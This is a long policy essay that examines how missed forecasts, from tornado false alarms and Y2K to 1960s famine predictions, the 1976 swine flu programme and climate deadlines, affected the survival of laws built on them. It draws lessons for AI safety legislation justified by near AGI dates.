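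People can stop fearing a danger and still take precautions against it, so fear is only part of what determines whether a law lasts. Later researchers have mostly studied behavior, and many have looked at responses to tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms make people much less likely to heed the next warning, the effect should be visible in these studies.

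### Tornado warnings

The best-known evidence for the effect is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held equal, areas where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) was one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. Simmons and Sutter estimated that a nationwide fall in the ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

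These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter did not directly observe whether people ignored warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked what each person had done and compared the answers with the county's false-alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that a ratio 20 percentage points higher would cut the odds of acting by about a third.

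The same people had little idea how often warnings in their area were false. Almost 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "never", although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did but not what they believed the ratio to be, and nobody has a good explanation for that. Only 11 percent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

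A later, larger study did not find this effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39 percent, while the true average for their counties was about 87 percent. The true ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Lim and colleagues concluded that the worry about complacency may be "overblown".

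Survey respondents also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning itself, and no more anger. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44 percent said it would make them more critical of those warnings. People don't always do what they tell a survey they would do, so the findings about past behaviour are stronger evidence.

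The two surveys may disagree partly because of where they took place. In about 30 percent of the southeastern data, every tornado warning in the county had been a false alarm, and the average false alarm rate was close to 100 percent, which left little variation with which to detect an effect. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods also mostly found no effect. False alarms probably reduce response to tornado warnings somewhat, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Most people seem to keep listening to the warnings even though most are false alarms.

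### An experiment with road salt

An experiment can control how often a warning is wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a company that salts roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account. On each of 60 nights, each student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. A student who didn't salt lost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent, since 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000.

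Most students also got advice from a computer aid. LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which the aid recommended salt. Raising this threshold led to fewer false alarms but more misses on the 18 freezing nights. The table combines students who saw only the advice with those who also saw the probability of freezing. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6, and a compliance score of 1.00 means that students decided as they would have without advice.

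| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the aid that warned most often the least, and followed it less than the two in the middle. But they also largely disregarded the aid that warned least often, which had missed 11 freezing nights. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent didn't significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. The experiment can't show what a much bigger change would do, because even the aid that warned least often was wrong more than half the time.

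Telling students the probability worked better than reducing the false alarms. When the aid used the 20 percent threshold, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions. LeClerc thought a stated probability makes a mismatch between forecast and outcome look less like an error. In an earlier experiment with the same task, students who first received a run of poor forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

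This supports the forecasters who publish ranges and probabilities, as Lifland and colleagues do, over campaigners who give a single year. But in that earlier experiment, when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23 percent and salting was still worthwhile, students who saw that probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A legislator who hears "a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2027" may likewise decide to do nothing, even if that chance would justify the law.

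### Whether an early date wins support at all

If a predicted date passes without the predicted event, the only support that can be lost is the support the date had added. In March 2024, two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested how much support an early date adds. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace human workers in a wide range of professions, with a different year for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

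UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment but did not change the policies they wanted. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

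Menon and Zhang did not ask about audits, incident reports or pauses, and the fear of losing a job differs from the fear of losing control of an AI system. Their participants also read one short text, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months and often targets legislators and donors more than the public. Still, the result bears on the earlier worked example, in which citing a near date for AGI raised the chance of passing a law from 0.3 to 0.5. If it raises that chance only to 0.35, the urgent campaign is the better choice only when the chance of early AGI is above about 66 percent, rather than 9 percent.

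The date by which many Americans expected AGI may also have passed without their noticing. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a nationally representative survey from 2023. Among respondents who thought AGI would come at all, the median guess was two years away, in 2025. The survey also found widespread support for slowing down and regulating advanced AI, and the later polls and state laws give no sign that this support collapsed when 2025 ended. Some respondents may have decided that AGI had arrived, or never thought about their guess again.

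### What carries over from the weather

A tornado warning lasts less than an hour, and people in a tornado-prone county get several a year. Real tornadoes strike between the false alarms and remind people why the warnings exist. AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have no correct prediction of its arrival to offset a failed one. The nearest substitute is a smaller event of the kind they described, such as the Hugging Face breach.

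People also learn about false tornado warnings and failed AGI forecasts differently. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was a false alarm or why, which may explain how a county can have a false alarm ratio of 87 percent while its residents think it is 39 percent. AGI forecasts have opponents who want the errors known. Sacks and Krishnan declared one forecast wrong more than two years before its date. An error that people hear about repeatedly could do more damage than dozens they barely notice.

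The precautions differ too. Someone who shelters during a false alarm loses half an hour and may naturally feel relieved. A company that has paid for three years of audits before an uneventful 2028 is unlikely to feel grateful, and it can hire a lobbyist. Most voters pay nothing visible for an audit law and have no precaution to give up, so the false-alarm effect among the public may matter less than resentment among the few who paid.

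The tornado surveys also suggest that people judge why a warning failed. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 percent described a warning without just cause, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. Trump's charge that AI takeover is a hoax encourages voters to take the second view. Voters are more likely to take the first view if forecasters published their reasoning and uncertainty beforehand. But people's definition of a false alarm did not reliably predict whether they took shelter, so convincing voters that a failed forecast was reasonable may help the forecaster's reputation more than the law.

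### The year 2000 problem

Y2K, the year 2000 computer problem, is a closer comparison because it was one warning with one date, and Congress passed legislation on it. To save memory, programmers had for decades stored years as two digits, so in 2000 a program would read "00" and might take it for 1900. A system calculating the age of someone born in 1940 would subtract 40 from 0 and get minus 40. Errors like this could stop payments or corrupt records, and few organisations knew how many of their systems contained them.

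Engineers could test a computer for the Y2K bug without a theory of future technology, by setting its clock forward to 1 January 2000, but they couldn't easily predict whether thousands of small faults would combine to bring down power grids, banks or air traffic control.

To fix Y2K problems, companies needed to tell customers and suppliers which products worked, but their lawyers feared that any such statement could be used against them in court. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, protected companies from liability for honest statements about Y2K that turned out to be wrong, but not for statements they knew were false. It also gave them a temporary exemption from antitrust law so that they could work on the problem together.

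The Y2K Act followed in July 1999 and dealt with the lawsuits that Congress expected. Before suing, a customer usually had to notify the company and give it up to 90 days to respond and fix the fault. The act capped punitive damages against small businesses and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. It excluded personal injury claims and covered only failures that occurred before 1 January 2003.

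The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. 1 January 2000 then passed quietly, with the power on and the banks opening as usual, but some systems did fail. The Pentagon could not process data from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a laboratory computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

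People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a crisis or were largely unnecessary. The US Senate's special committee on Y2K titled its final report, published that February, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The main evidence on the other side is that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, along with many small American firms, had done much less to prepare and also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that organisations could have waited to fix many of the less important systems until they failed.

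That comparison weakens the most alarming forecasts more than it weakens the case for repairs. Countries with smaller repair budgets often relied less on old computer systems. They also benefited from repairs made elsewhere, because a software company that had corrected its product for American customers could sell the corrected version in Italy. Late starters could copy methods that early ones had paid to develop. A bank with 30-year-old payment software had good reason to repair it before the deadline, whatever happened to a small firm with two desktop computers. Most likely, the fault was real, repairs prevented serious trouble in some large systems, and many organisations spent more than they needed to.

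The uneventful start of 2000 became a joke about experts, but it had little effect on the two Y2K laws, which Congress let expire. This is only weak comfort for supporters of AI safety laws, because the Y2K laws protected businesses from lawsuits instead of placing duties on them, so no industry wanted them repealed. An audit requirement would have had richer opponents if the danger it was written for had failed to appear.

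### The 1976 swine flu programme

In the American swine flu programme of 1976, the precaution taken after a false alarm itself caused harm. That January, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died in early February. Laboratory tests found a strain of swine flu in several of the sick, and scientists believed it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. Later blood tests suggested that around 200 soldiers had caught the strain.

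The forecast was that the virus might return in the autumn and cause another pandemic. David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating almost the whole population. Waiting for a second outbreak would have left too little time to make and distribute the vaccine. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced the plan with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, and Congress soon provided $135 million.

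The vaccine makers' insurers then refused to cover claims for side effects, and the makers would not supply the vaccine without cover. Congress resolved this in August by passing the National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976, which let injured people claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The act passed soon after a mysterious pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Some feared at first that it was swine flu. By the time the act passed, health officials had found no further outbreak of the Fort Dix virus anywhere, even during the southern hemisphere's winter.

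Vaccination began on 1 October. Within ten weeks, about 45 million people, roughly one American in five, had been vaccinated. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause temporary paralysis and sometimes death. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies around 450 extra cases. That risk would have been small compared with the vaccine's benefit in a pandemic as bad as 1918. But no pandemic came, so there was no benefit to weigh against the risk, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. People later filed more than 4,000 claims against the government under the August act.

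Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary, dismissed Sencer and asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they faulted the officials for overconfidence in theories based on thin evidence and for deciding more than they had to at the time, but not for taking a possible pandemic seriously. The government needed to order vaccine in March, but it could have stored the vaccine and watched for a second outbreak before committing itself to injecting everyone in October. Officials also never settled in advance what news would make them reconsider, so months without a new case did not stop the programme.

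Neustadt and Fineberg considered the damage to the credibility of public health agencies one of the 1976 programme's main harms, and thought officials had paid it too little attention. It is harder to say how long that damage lasted. In 2009, when a different swine flu caused a pandemic, the government again bought vaccine for the whole country, and about a quarter of Americans took it, a slightly larger share than in 1976. But the 2009 virus was already spreading, which made the warning much easier to believe, and a third of a century had passed. Officials had also learned from Neustadt and Fineberg's book, so they ordered the vaccine first and decided on the vaccination campaign separately.

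An AI law can be designed the same way. Incident reports and a government testing office are like ordering the vaccine, because they prepare for a danger without assuming it will come. A moratorium on data centers is closer to injecting everyone, because it immediately burdens people who may never have been at risk. If AGI is late, people are much more likely to remember the second kind of measure as harmful.

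### Telling a danger averted from one that never existed

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that alone can't settle whether precautions prevented it. Suppose that before New Year's Day 2000, someone thinks Y2K is as likely to be a serious danger as not. If it is, repairs give the day a 90 percent chance of passing quietly; if it isn't, the chance is 99 percent. After a quiet day, this person's estimate of the chance that the danger was real should fall only from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48 percent. Someone who was already sure either way will stay sure.

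Y2K and the 1976 swine flu left better evidence of whether precautions prevented a disaster than the fact that none happened. Some of it comes from what happened to those who took no precautions, as with Italy's computers. The order of events also helps. The swine flu virus had failed to spread for months before anyone was vaccinated, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no epidemic. The Y2K repairs came before the deadline, so they could explain why little went wrong.

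Supporters could not credit most AI safety laws with an uneventful 2027. Illinois's first audits do not start until 2028. The duties in California's SB 53 already apply, but they are meant to make AI development safer, not to stop AGI from arriving, so crediting the law with the absence of AGI would be a bad argument. Supporters could more reasonably say that it had helped to prevent an accident, if they could point to a particular danger that a developer had found and fixed because of the law. Only a real slowdown, like the voluntary one that Amodei has called for, could plausibly have delayed AGI.

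With AI, too, it is difficult to compare those who took precautions with those who didn't. A model developed in California can be used in every other state, so if California's law makes it safer, Texas benefits as well. As with corrected software in Italy, an opponent could point to Texas as proof that the law had been unnecessary. Incident reports would help, because a record of near misses is evidence about a danger that didn't materialise. Ford's advisers lacked such evidence, whereas engineers before 2000 got it by setting their clocks forward.

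The Y2K forecast could be checked on a known date, and by the first week of January 2000 both sides knew what had to be explained. AGI forecasts have no such date, because the abilities that would make up AGI are arriving at different times and a forecast spread over decades can't fail on a single day. AI laws therefore avoid a sudden public failure of the forecast used to justify them. But opponents can declare the forecast wrong in any month when a product disappoints, as they did after GPT-5, and forecasters can keep moving the date without ever having to concede.

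Congress could end the Y2K Act's coverage in 2003 because it knew when the faults would appear. A law written for the arrival of AGI has no equivalent date. Its drafters can pick a year for Congress to review it, but that year will be a guess, and people will still disagree about whether the danger has passed or ever existed.

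## Population forecasts of the 1960s and the policies built on them

In the late 1960s, several American writers predicted that population growth would cause mass famine within a few years. Like AGI forecasts, and unlike the Y2K warnings, these predictions concerned a gradual process with no single deadline. Governments also adopted population policies that lasted for decades after the famines were supposed to occur, so researchers can study what sustained those policies and what ended them.

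### The dated famines

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, expected that by 1975 poor countries would need more food than America could spare. They proposed a system of triage in which America would feed the countries it could save and send nothing to those it couldn't, including India and Egypt.

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, reached far more people. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he and his wife Anne drafted it in about three weeks because the head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, hoped it would influence that year's presidential election.

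Ehrlich changed the dates of the famines he predicted. In a 1967 article, which the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes, he expected vast famines "between 1970 and 1985". He put them in the 1970s in the first edition of *The Population Bomb*, and in the 1970s and 1980s in the 1971 revision. In the revision he also predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s. He wanted population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

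In the same chapter, Ehrlich made an argument that did not depend on a near date. If the population kept doubling every 35 years, in about 900 years there would be some 100 people for every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the sea, so growth has to stop at some point. But Ehrlich thought 900 years was much too far off to worry about, and he based his case on the next nine years because he believed the world was running out of food. Some evidence supported this belief. In 1966, the world's population grew by about 70 million while food production did not grow at all, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

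### What happened instead

India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted high-yielding varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. By 1974, according to Econlib (2014), India grew enough grain to feed itself. Ehrlich had heard of the new varieties but thought they could delay famine by a decade or two at best.

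The 1970s did have famines. Smith College puts the death toll of the food crisis of 1972 to 1975 at about 2 million, while Ehrlich had predicted at least 100 million deaths for the decade. He had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but the rate fell from about 13 deaths per 1,000 people a year to about 10 by the late 1980s.

Ehrlich's population forecast was much better than his food forecast. The population doubled from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, which took 43 years rather than the 35 he forecast. Birth control cannot explain why the famines he forecast for the 1970s didn't happen, since most of the people who needed food in 1975 were already alive when he wrote. Birth rates fell later, from about five children per woman worldwide in the late 1960s to about 2.3 now. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries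 pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich later credited the decline to education, especially for women, new jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of large families.

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if their total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total was lower. All five prices fell, although the population grew by about 800 million, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The historian Paul Sabin notes in *The Bet* (2013) that luck played a part, since Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. The wager covered only metals, so it couldn't settle whether people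 would starve or whether governments should pay for contraception, but it gave Simon's side a simple story about a doomsayer who lost a bet and had to pay.

Until his death in March 2026, Ehrlich maintained that the danger was real and only the timing was off. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called the original book's basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, or five to seven million a year. He had predicted a minimum of ten million a year for the 1970s, and people were already dying of hunger on the scale of the 2009 estimate when he wrote the book.

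In a 2015 interview, Paul Ehrlich recalled once saying he would bet that England would not exist in 2000. He conceded that it did, but said timing "to an ecologist is very very different than timing to an average person" (Econlib, 2015). *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)* (Null, 2015) reports that he also said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

This is a fair defence of a general warning that people can exhaust soil, water or fisheries, but not of the policies, because Ehrlich used the dates to justify them. A government that expects mass starvation within nine years might consider compulsion. If it has a century, it can build schools and clinics first and see whether people choose smaller families, as they mostly did.

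### India's sterilisation drive

India's family-planning programme began in 1951, before Ehrlich wrote his book. The Association for Asian Studies describes pressure from Western governments for a crash programme, and a World Bank loan of $66 million for sterilisation between 1972 and 1980. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* argues that Ehrlich's book made policymakers and donors more afraid of India's population growth. That is plausible, and in the book he supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. But the fear was older than the book. In the autumn of 1965, President Lyndon Johnson promoted the theme of a world food crisis to get food aid for India through Congress, according to the American Enterprise Institute, which draws on Nick Cullather's history *The Hungry World*.

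The worst coercion began for reasons that had little to do with food. In June 1975, a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral misconduct. Two weeks later she declared a state of emergency and jailed her opponents without trial (Scott, *Gender and Power*). Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes.

Officials made sterilisation a condition for irrigation water, ration cards, medical care and pay rises, and they gave quotas to policemen and train conductors, according to Matthew Connelly's history of population control, *Fatal Misconception* (2008, quoted in Econlib, 2008). Between April 1976 and February 1977, the campaign sterilised 8.3 million people, 6.2 million of them men, according to *Male sterilization and violence*. About 1.5 million men had been sterilised the previous year. In September 1976 alone there were over 1.7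 million sterilisations, as many as in an average year of the preceding decade (Aiyar, 2025, *The Emergency and politics of the body*).

By then India had been self-sufficient in grain for two years. The famine forecast had failed, but the harshest policy associated with it went ahead anyway.

The sterilisation drive ended when Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, which she had unexpectedly called in January. Her Congress party won 154 seats, down from 352 in 1971, and she and Sanjay both lost in their own constituencies. Malkin reported for TIME, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, that sterilisation "above everything else" had lost her the election, but that no one questioned India's need for effective family planning.

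The regional results support him. Congress won no seats in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, northern states where officials had enforced the sterilisation drive harshly, but won 41 of 42 in Andhra Pradesh in the south. Other abuses of the Emergency, such as mass arrests and slum clearance, were also worse in the north, so the results don't show how much of the loss was due to sterilisation. The new government renamed the programme "family welfare" and made it voluntary, and sterilisations dropped below one million the following year. The programme survived, and voters returned Gandhi to power in 1980.

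### China's one-child policy

China's leaders introduced the one-child policy in 1979 and extended it across the country in 1980 because they feared that population growth would absorb the gains from economic reform. Song Jian, a missile scientist who had encountered Western models of resource limits on a trip to Europe, projected for them that China would have more than four billion people within a century if women continued to have three children each. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979.

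To enforce China's one-child policy, doctors sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone. But the Communist Party had suggested from the start that the policy would be temporary. In an open letter to its members in September 1980, it wrote that a different policy would be possible in thirty years, when population pressure had eased.

The pressure eased much sooner. By the early 1990s, Chinese women were having fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number that keeps a population steady over time. The government still wrote its birth limits into a national law that took effect in 2002. The thirty years ended in 2010, but the leadership did not announce until October 2015 that every couple could have two children.

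Several things kept the policy going after its premise had weakened. Voters could not remove the government. Hundreds of thousands of officials worked in family planning, local governments kept the fines they collected from couples with extra children, and officials who missed birth targets could lose a promotion. Leaders also doubted the low birth figures because families hid children from the authorities, and some feared that births would jump if they relaxed the rules. Above all, leaders could treat each fall in the birth rate as proof that the policy was working and a reason to keep it, even though the fall was evidence that China no longer needed it. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) lists China among the countries that now encourage people to have more children.

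### American aid and the Mexico City policy

The United States began to fund family planning in poor countries in 1965, according to the Wilson Center. In the mid-1970s, as the Paddocks' forecast date passed, Charles Robinson, who chaired the government's committee on population policy, urged the president to expand the programme. By 1984, the United States provided about half of the world's spending on family planning aid, according to a press report in the CIA's files.

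In August 1984, the Reagan administration took a new position to a United Nations population conference in Mexico City. In the 13 July text of its statement (Reagan Library, *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (1)*), the administration called population growth "of itself, a neutral phenomenon". It blamed a "demographic overreaction" in the 1960s and 1970s partly on Western pessimism, and complained that scientific forecasts had to compete with "unsound, extremist scenarios". It also called people "the ultimate resource", the title of a 1981 book by Julian Simon.

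This is the clearest case of a government citing exaggerated population forecasts as a reason to oppose a population policy, but the passage on forecasts is a small part of the text. Reagan's officials named no forecaster and cited no missed date. They gave much more space to the argument that government control of economies had kept poor countries from growing. They also toned down the passage on forecasts. In a 30 May draft, held in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (6)*, they had written that "Doomsday scenarios took the place of realistic forecasts" and called the pessimism "pseudo-scientific".

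The final text is inconsistent about population growth because its later pages largely repeat a separate issue paper, found in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (5)*, which treats rapid growth as a burden. The final text calls growth neutral near the beginning, but ten pages later says that it "compounds already serious problems" and diverts resources from investment.

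Abortion had far more effect on funding. American law had barred the use of foreign aid for abortions since 1973. The new rule, which became known as the Mexico City policy, also denied American family-planning money to foreign private organisations that performed or actively promoted abortion as a method of family planning, even if they paid for that work from other funds. The International Planned Parenthood Federation had been receiving about $11 million a year. The Heritage Foundation's *Treating People as an Asset*, written before the conference, objected that the dispute over the White House draft's only two sentences on abortion was crowding out the economic argument. Abortion also dominated the debate in Mexico City, although only one of the 85 proposals mentioned it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Abortion divides population meeting*.

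Objections to coercion also influenced the policy. On 12 July, former senator James Buckley, the White House's choice to lead the delegation, asked the White House to deny family-planning funds to any nation that used coercion, and the next day's text included that condition. In 1985, Congress barred money for organisations that supported coercive programmes, and the administration soon used that law to cut off the UN's population fund because of the fund's work in China. The fund got no American money again until 1993.

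Later presidents treated the Mexico City policy as a rule about abortion. Bill Clinton ended it in 1993. George W. Bush restored it on 22 January 2001, citing his objection to abortion, and kept family-planning aid at $425 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Family Planning*. Barack Obama ended it, Donald Trump restored it, Joe Biden ended it and Trump restored it again in 2025. Each change followed a change of party in the White House, not news about famine. The second Trump administration also closed the US Agency for International Development and cancelled most of its family-planning work, as part of wider cuts to foreign aid.

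### How Title X outlived its forecasts

Title X of the Public Health Service Act pays for contraception and related care, mainly for Americans on low incomes. Congress passed it in 1970, when fear of overpopulation was near its peak. Its Senate sponsor, Joseph Tydings, had praised Ehrlich's 1967 article the day after the Washington Post reprinted it. President Richard Nixon had told Congress in 1969 that population growth was one of the most serious challenges of the last third of the century.

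But Nixon had also said that "no American woman should be denied access to family planning assistance" because she was poor, and Congress built the programme around that aim. The act offers voluntary services to anyone who wants them. It sets no target for births or population size, and it bars its funds from programmes that treat abortion as a method of family planning. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 298 votes to 32.

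The demographic argument soon weakened in the United States, where from 1972 women were having too few children to replace the population in the long run. By 1974 the government was already describing its programmes differently, saying in a statement held by the Ford Library that it was concerned about growing numbers but "equally concerned" to help parents avoid conceiving a child they did not want. Supporters have since defended Title X as health care, pointing to tests for sexually transmitted infections and screening for cervical cancer as well as contraception. They could do so without Congress rewriting the act, because the act's duties had served individual patients from the start.

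Title X has survived but is not secure, and its opponents have not needed to mention Ehrlich to attack it. Its formal authorisation expired in 1985, and it has depended on annual budget votes ever since. Funding stayed at about $286 million a year for the decade to 2024, with no increase for inflation. Presidents of both parties have rewritten the rules on what clinics may tell patients about abortion. After Trump's first administration tightened them in 2019, many clinics left the programme, and the number of patients fell from 3.9 million in 2018 to 1.5 million in 2020, though the pandemic caused some of that drop. In 2025, Trump's second administration proposed ending the funding altogether.

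Supporters of an AI law could change its justification in the same way if its duties are useful without AGI. But few voters would notice if a developer stopped sending audits to a state office, whereas Title X has the advantage of serving millions of patients who notice when their clinics close.

### Whether the missed dates brought the policies down

Support for these policies survived the missed famine dates. Title X's funding grew from $6 million in 1971 to $162 million in 1980. Congress cut it to $124 million for 1982, but it was cutting many domestic programmes that year at the request of a new president who also opposed abortion. Abroad, the American position reversed again in 1994, when Clinton's delegation to a UN conference in Cairo supported efforts to slow population growth, although no great famine had borne out Ehrlich's forecasts in the meantime. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.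 Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade* (1994), Jason Finkle attributed both the 1984 and the 1994 positions to domestic politics.

The missed dates probably had a smaller effect. They made it easier for Reagan's officials to call earlier policy an overreaction, and supporters of family-planning aid lost their most urgent argument. If tens of millions of people had been starving in 1984, an American delegation could hardly have called population growth neutral. But the administration could still have refused to fund groups that performed abortions, and its anti-abortion supporters would still have wanted it to.

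These four policies may also make laws based on dated forecasts look more durable than they are, because each had purposes besides preventing famine by a given year. The proposals that relied most on the dates never became law. The United States did not adopt the Paddocks' triage or create the powerful federal population department that Ehrlich wanted, so nobody can know whether they would have survived 1975. Among the AI bills, Sanders's data center moratorium is closer to those proposals than to Title X, so the survival of family-planning programmes is little evidence that the moratorium would last.

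## Missed climate dates and the fate of climate laws

None of the population laws contained Ehrlich's famine dates. Climate laws often contain dates, and campaigners for those laws have named many more, so climate policy allows a comparison between dates written into law and dates used only in campaigns.

People use "climate deadline" to mean several things. A scientist may predict that a particular harm will happen by a certain year. A campaigner may say that governments must act by a certain year to avoid a harm that could come decades later. A legislature may order emissions to fall to a given level by a certain year. If the year passes and little has changed, the scientist was wrong, but the campaigner may have been right that it would then be too late to avoid the later harm. The government has missed the legislature's target, which was a requirement, not a forecast.

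### Three dates and how critics retell them

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, Al Gore said that some models suggested a 75 percent chance that the Arctic would be free of ice during some summer months within five to seven years. The researcher he cited, Wieslaw Maslowski, told a newspaper that he would never give so exact a likelihood. Critics often retell this as a flat prediction that the ice would be gone by 2014, which leaves out the odds and the word "summer". But they are right that the ice did not disappear. When Gore's period ended in 2016, the Arctic still had about 4 million square kilometres of ice at its September low.

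The best-known deadline for action comes from an October 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The panel found that to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Because 2030 was 12 years away, newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody addressed climate change. Critics quoted her without the condition, and she replied that she had not meant it literally.

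Twelve years was a fair summary of how long the 1.5°C limit would remain achievable. The IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 580 billion tonnes for an even chance. At the emission rate of the time, 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last 10 years and about 14 years. The figure was not an estimate of when disaster would strike, since the damage from warming grows gradually both below and above 1.5°C.

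A deadline for action can embarrass its supporters even if critics quote it correctly. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* revisited the essay in 2020. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic and then rose to new records. People who accepted the deadline should now consider the Paris goals almost unattainable, and if they still campaign for those goals, critics can say the deadline was a bluff.

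Scotland's 2019 climate act required emissions in 2030 to be 75 percent below their 1990 level. Ministers gave up that target in April 2024 but kept the most important one, net zero by 2045, although some headlines said that Scotland had scrapped its climate targets.

### What happens as the dates pass

*Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 (61 percent) had passed without the catastrophe. About 43 percent of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while other forecasters did so in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were also less visible online, so the public is more likely to see the forecasts that don't mention it, which will look worst later.

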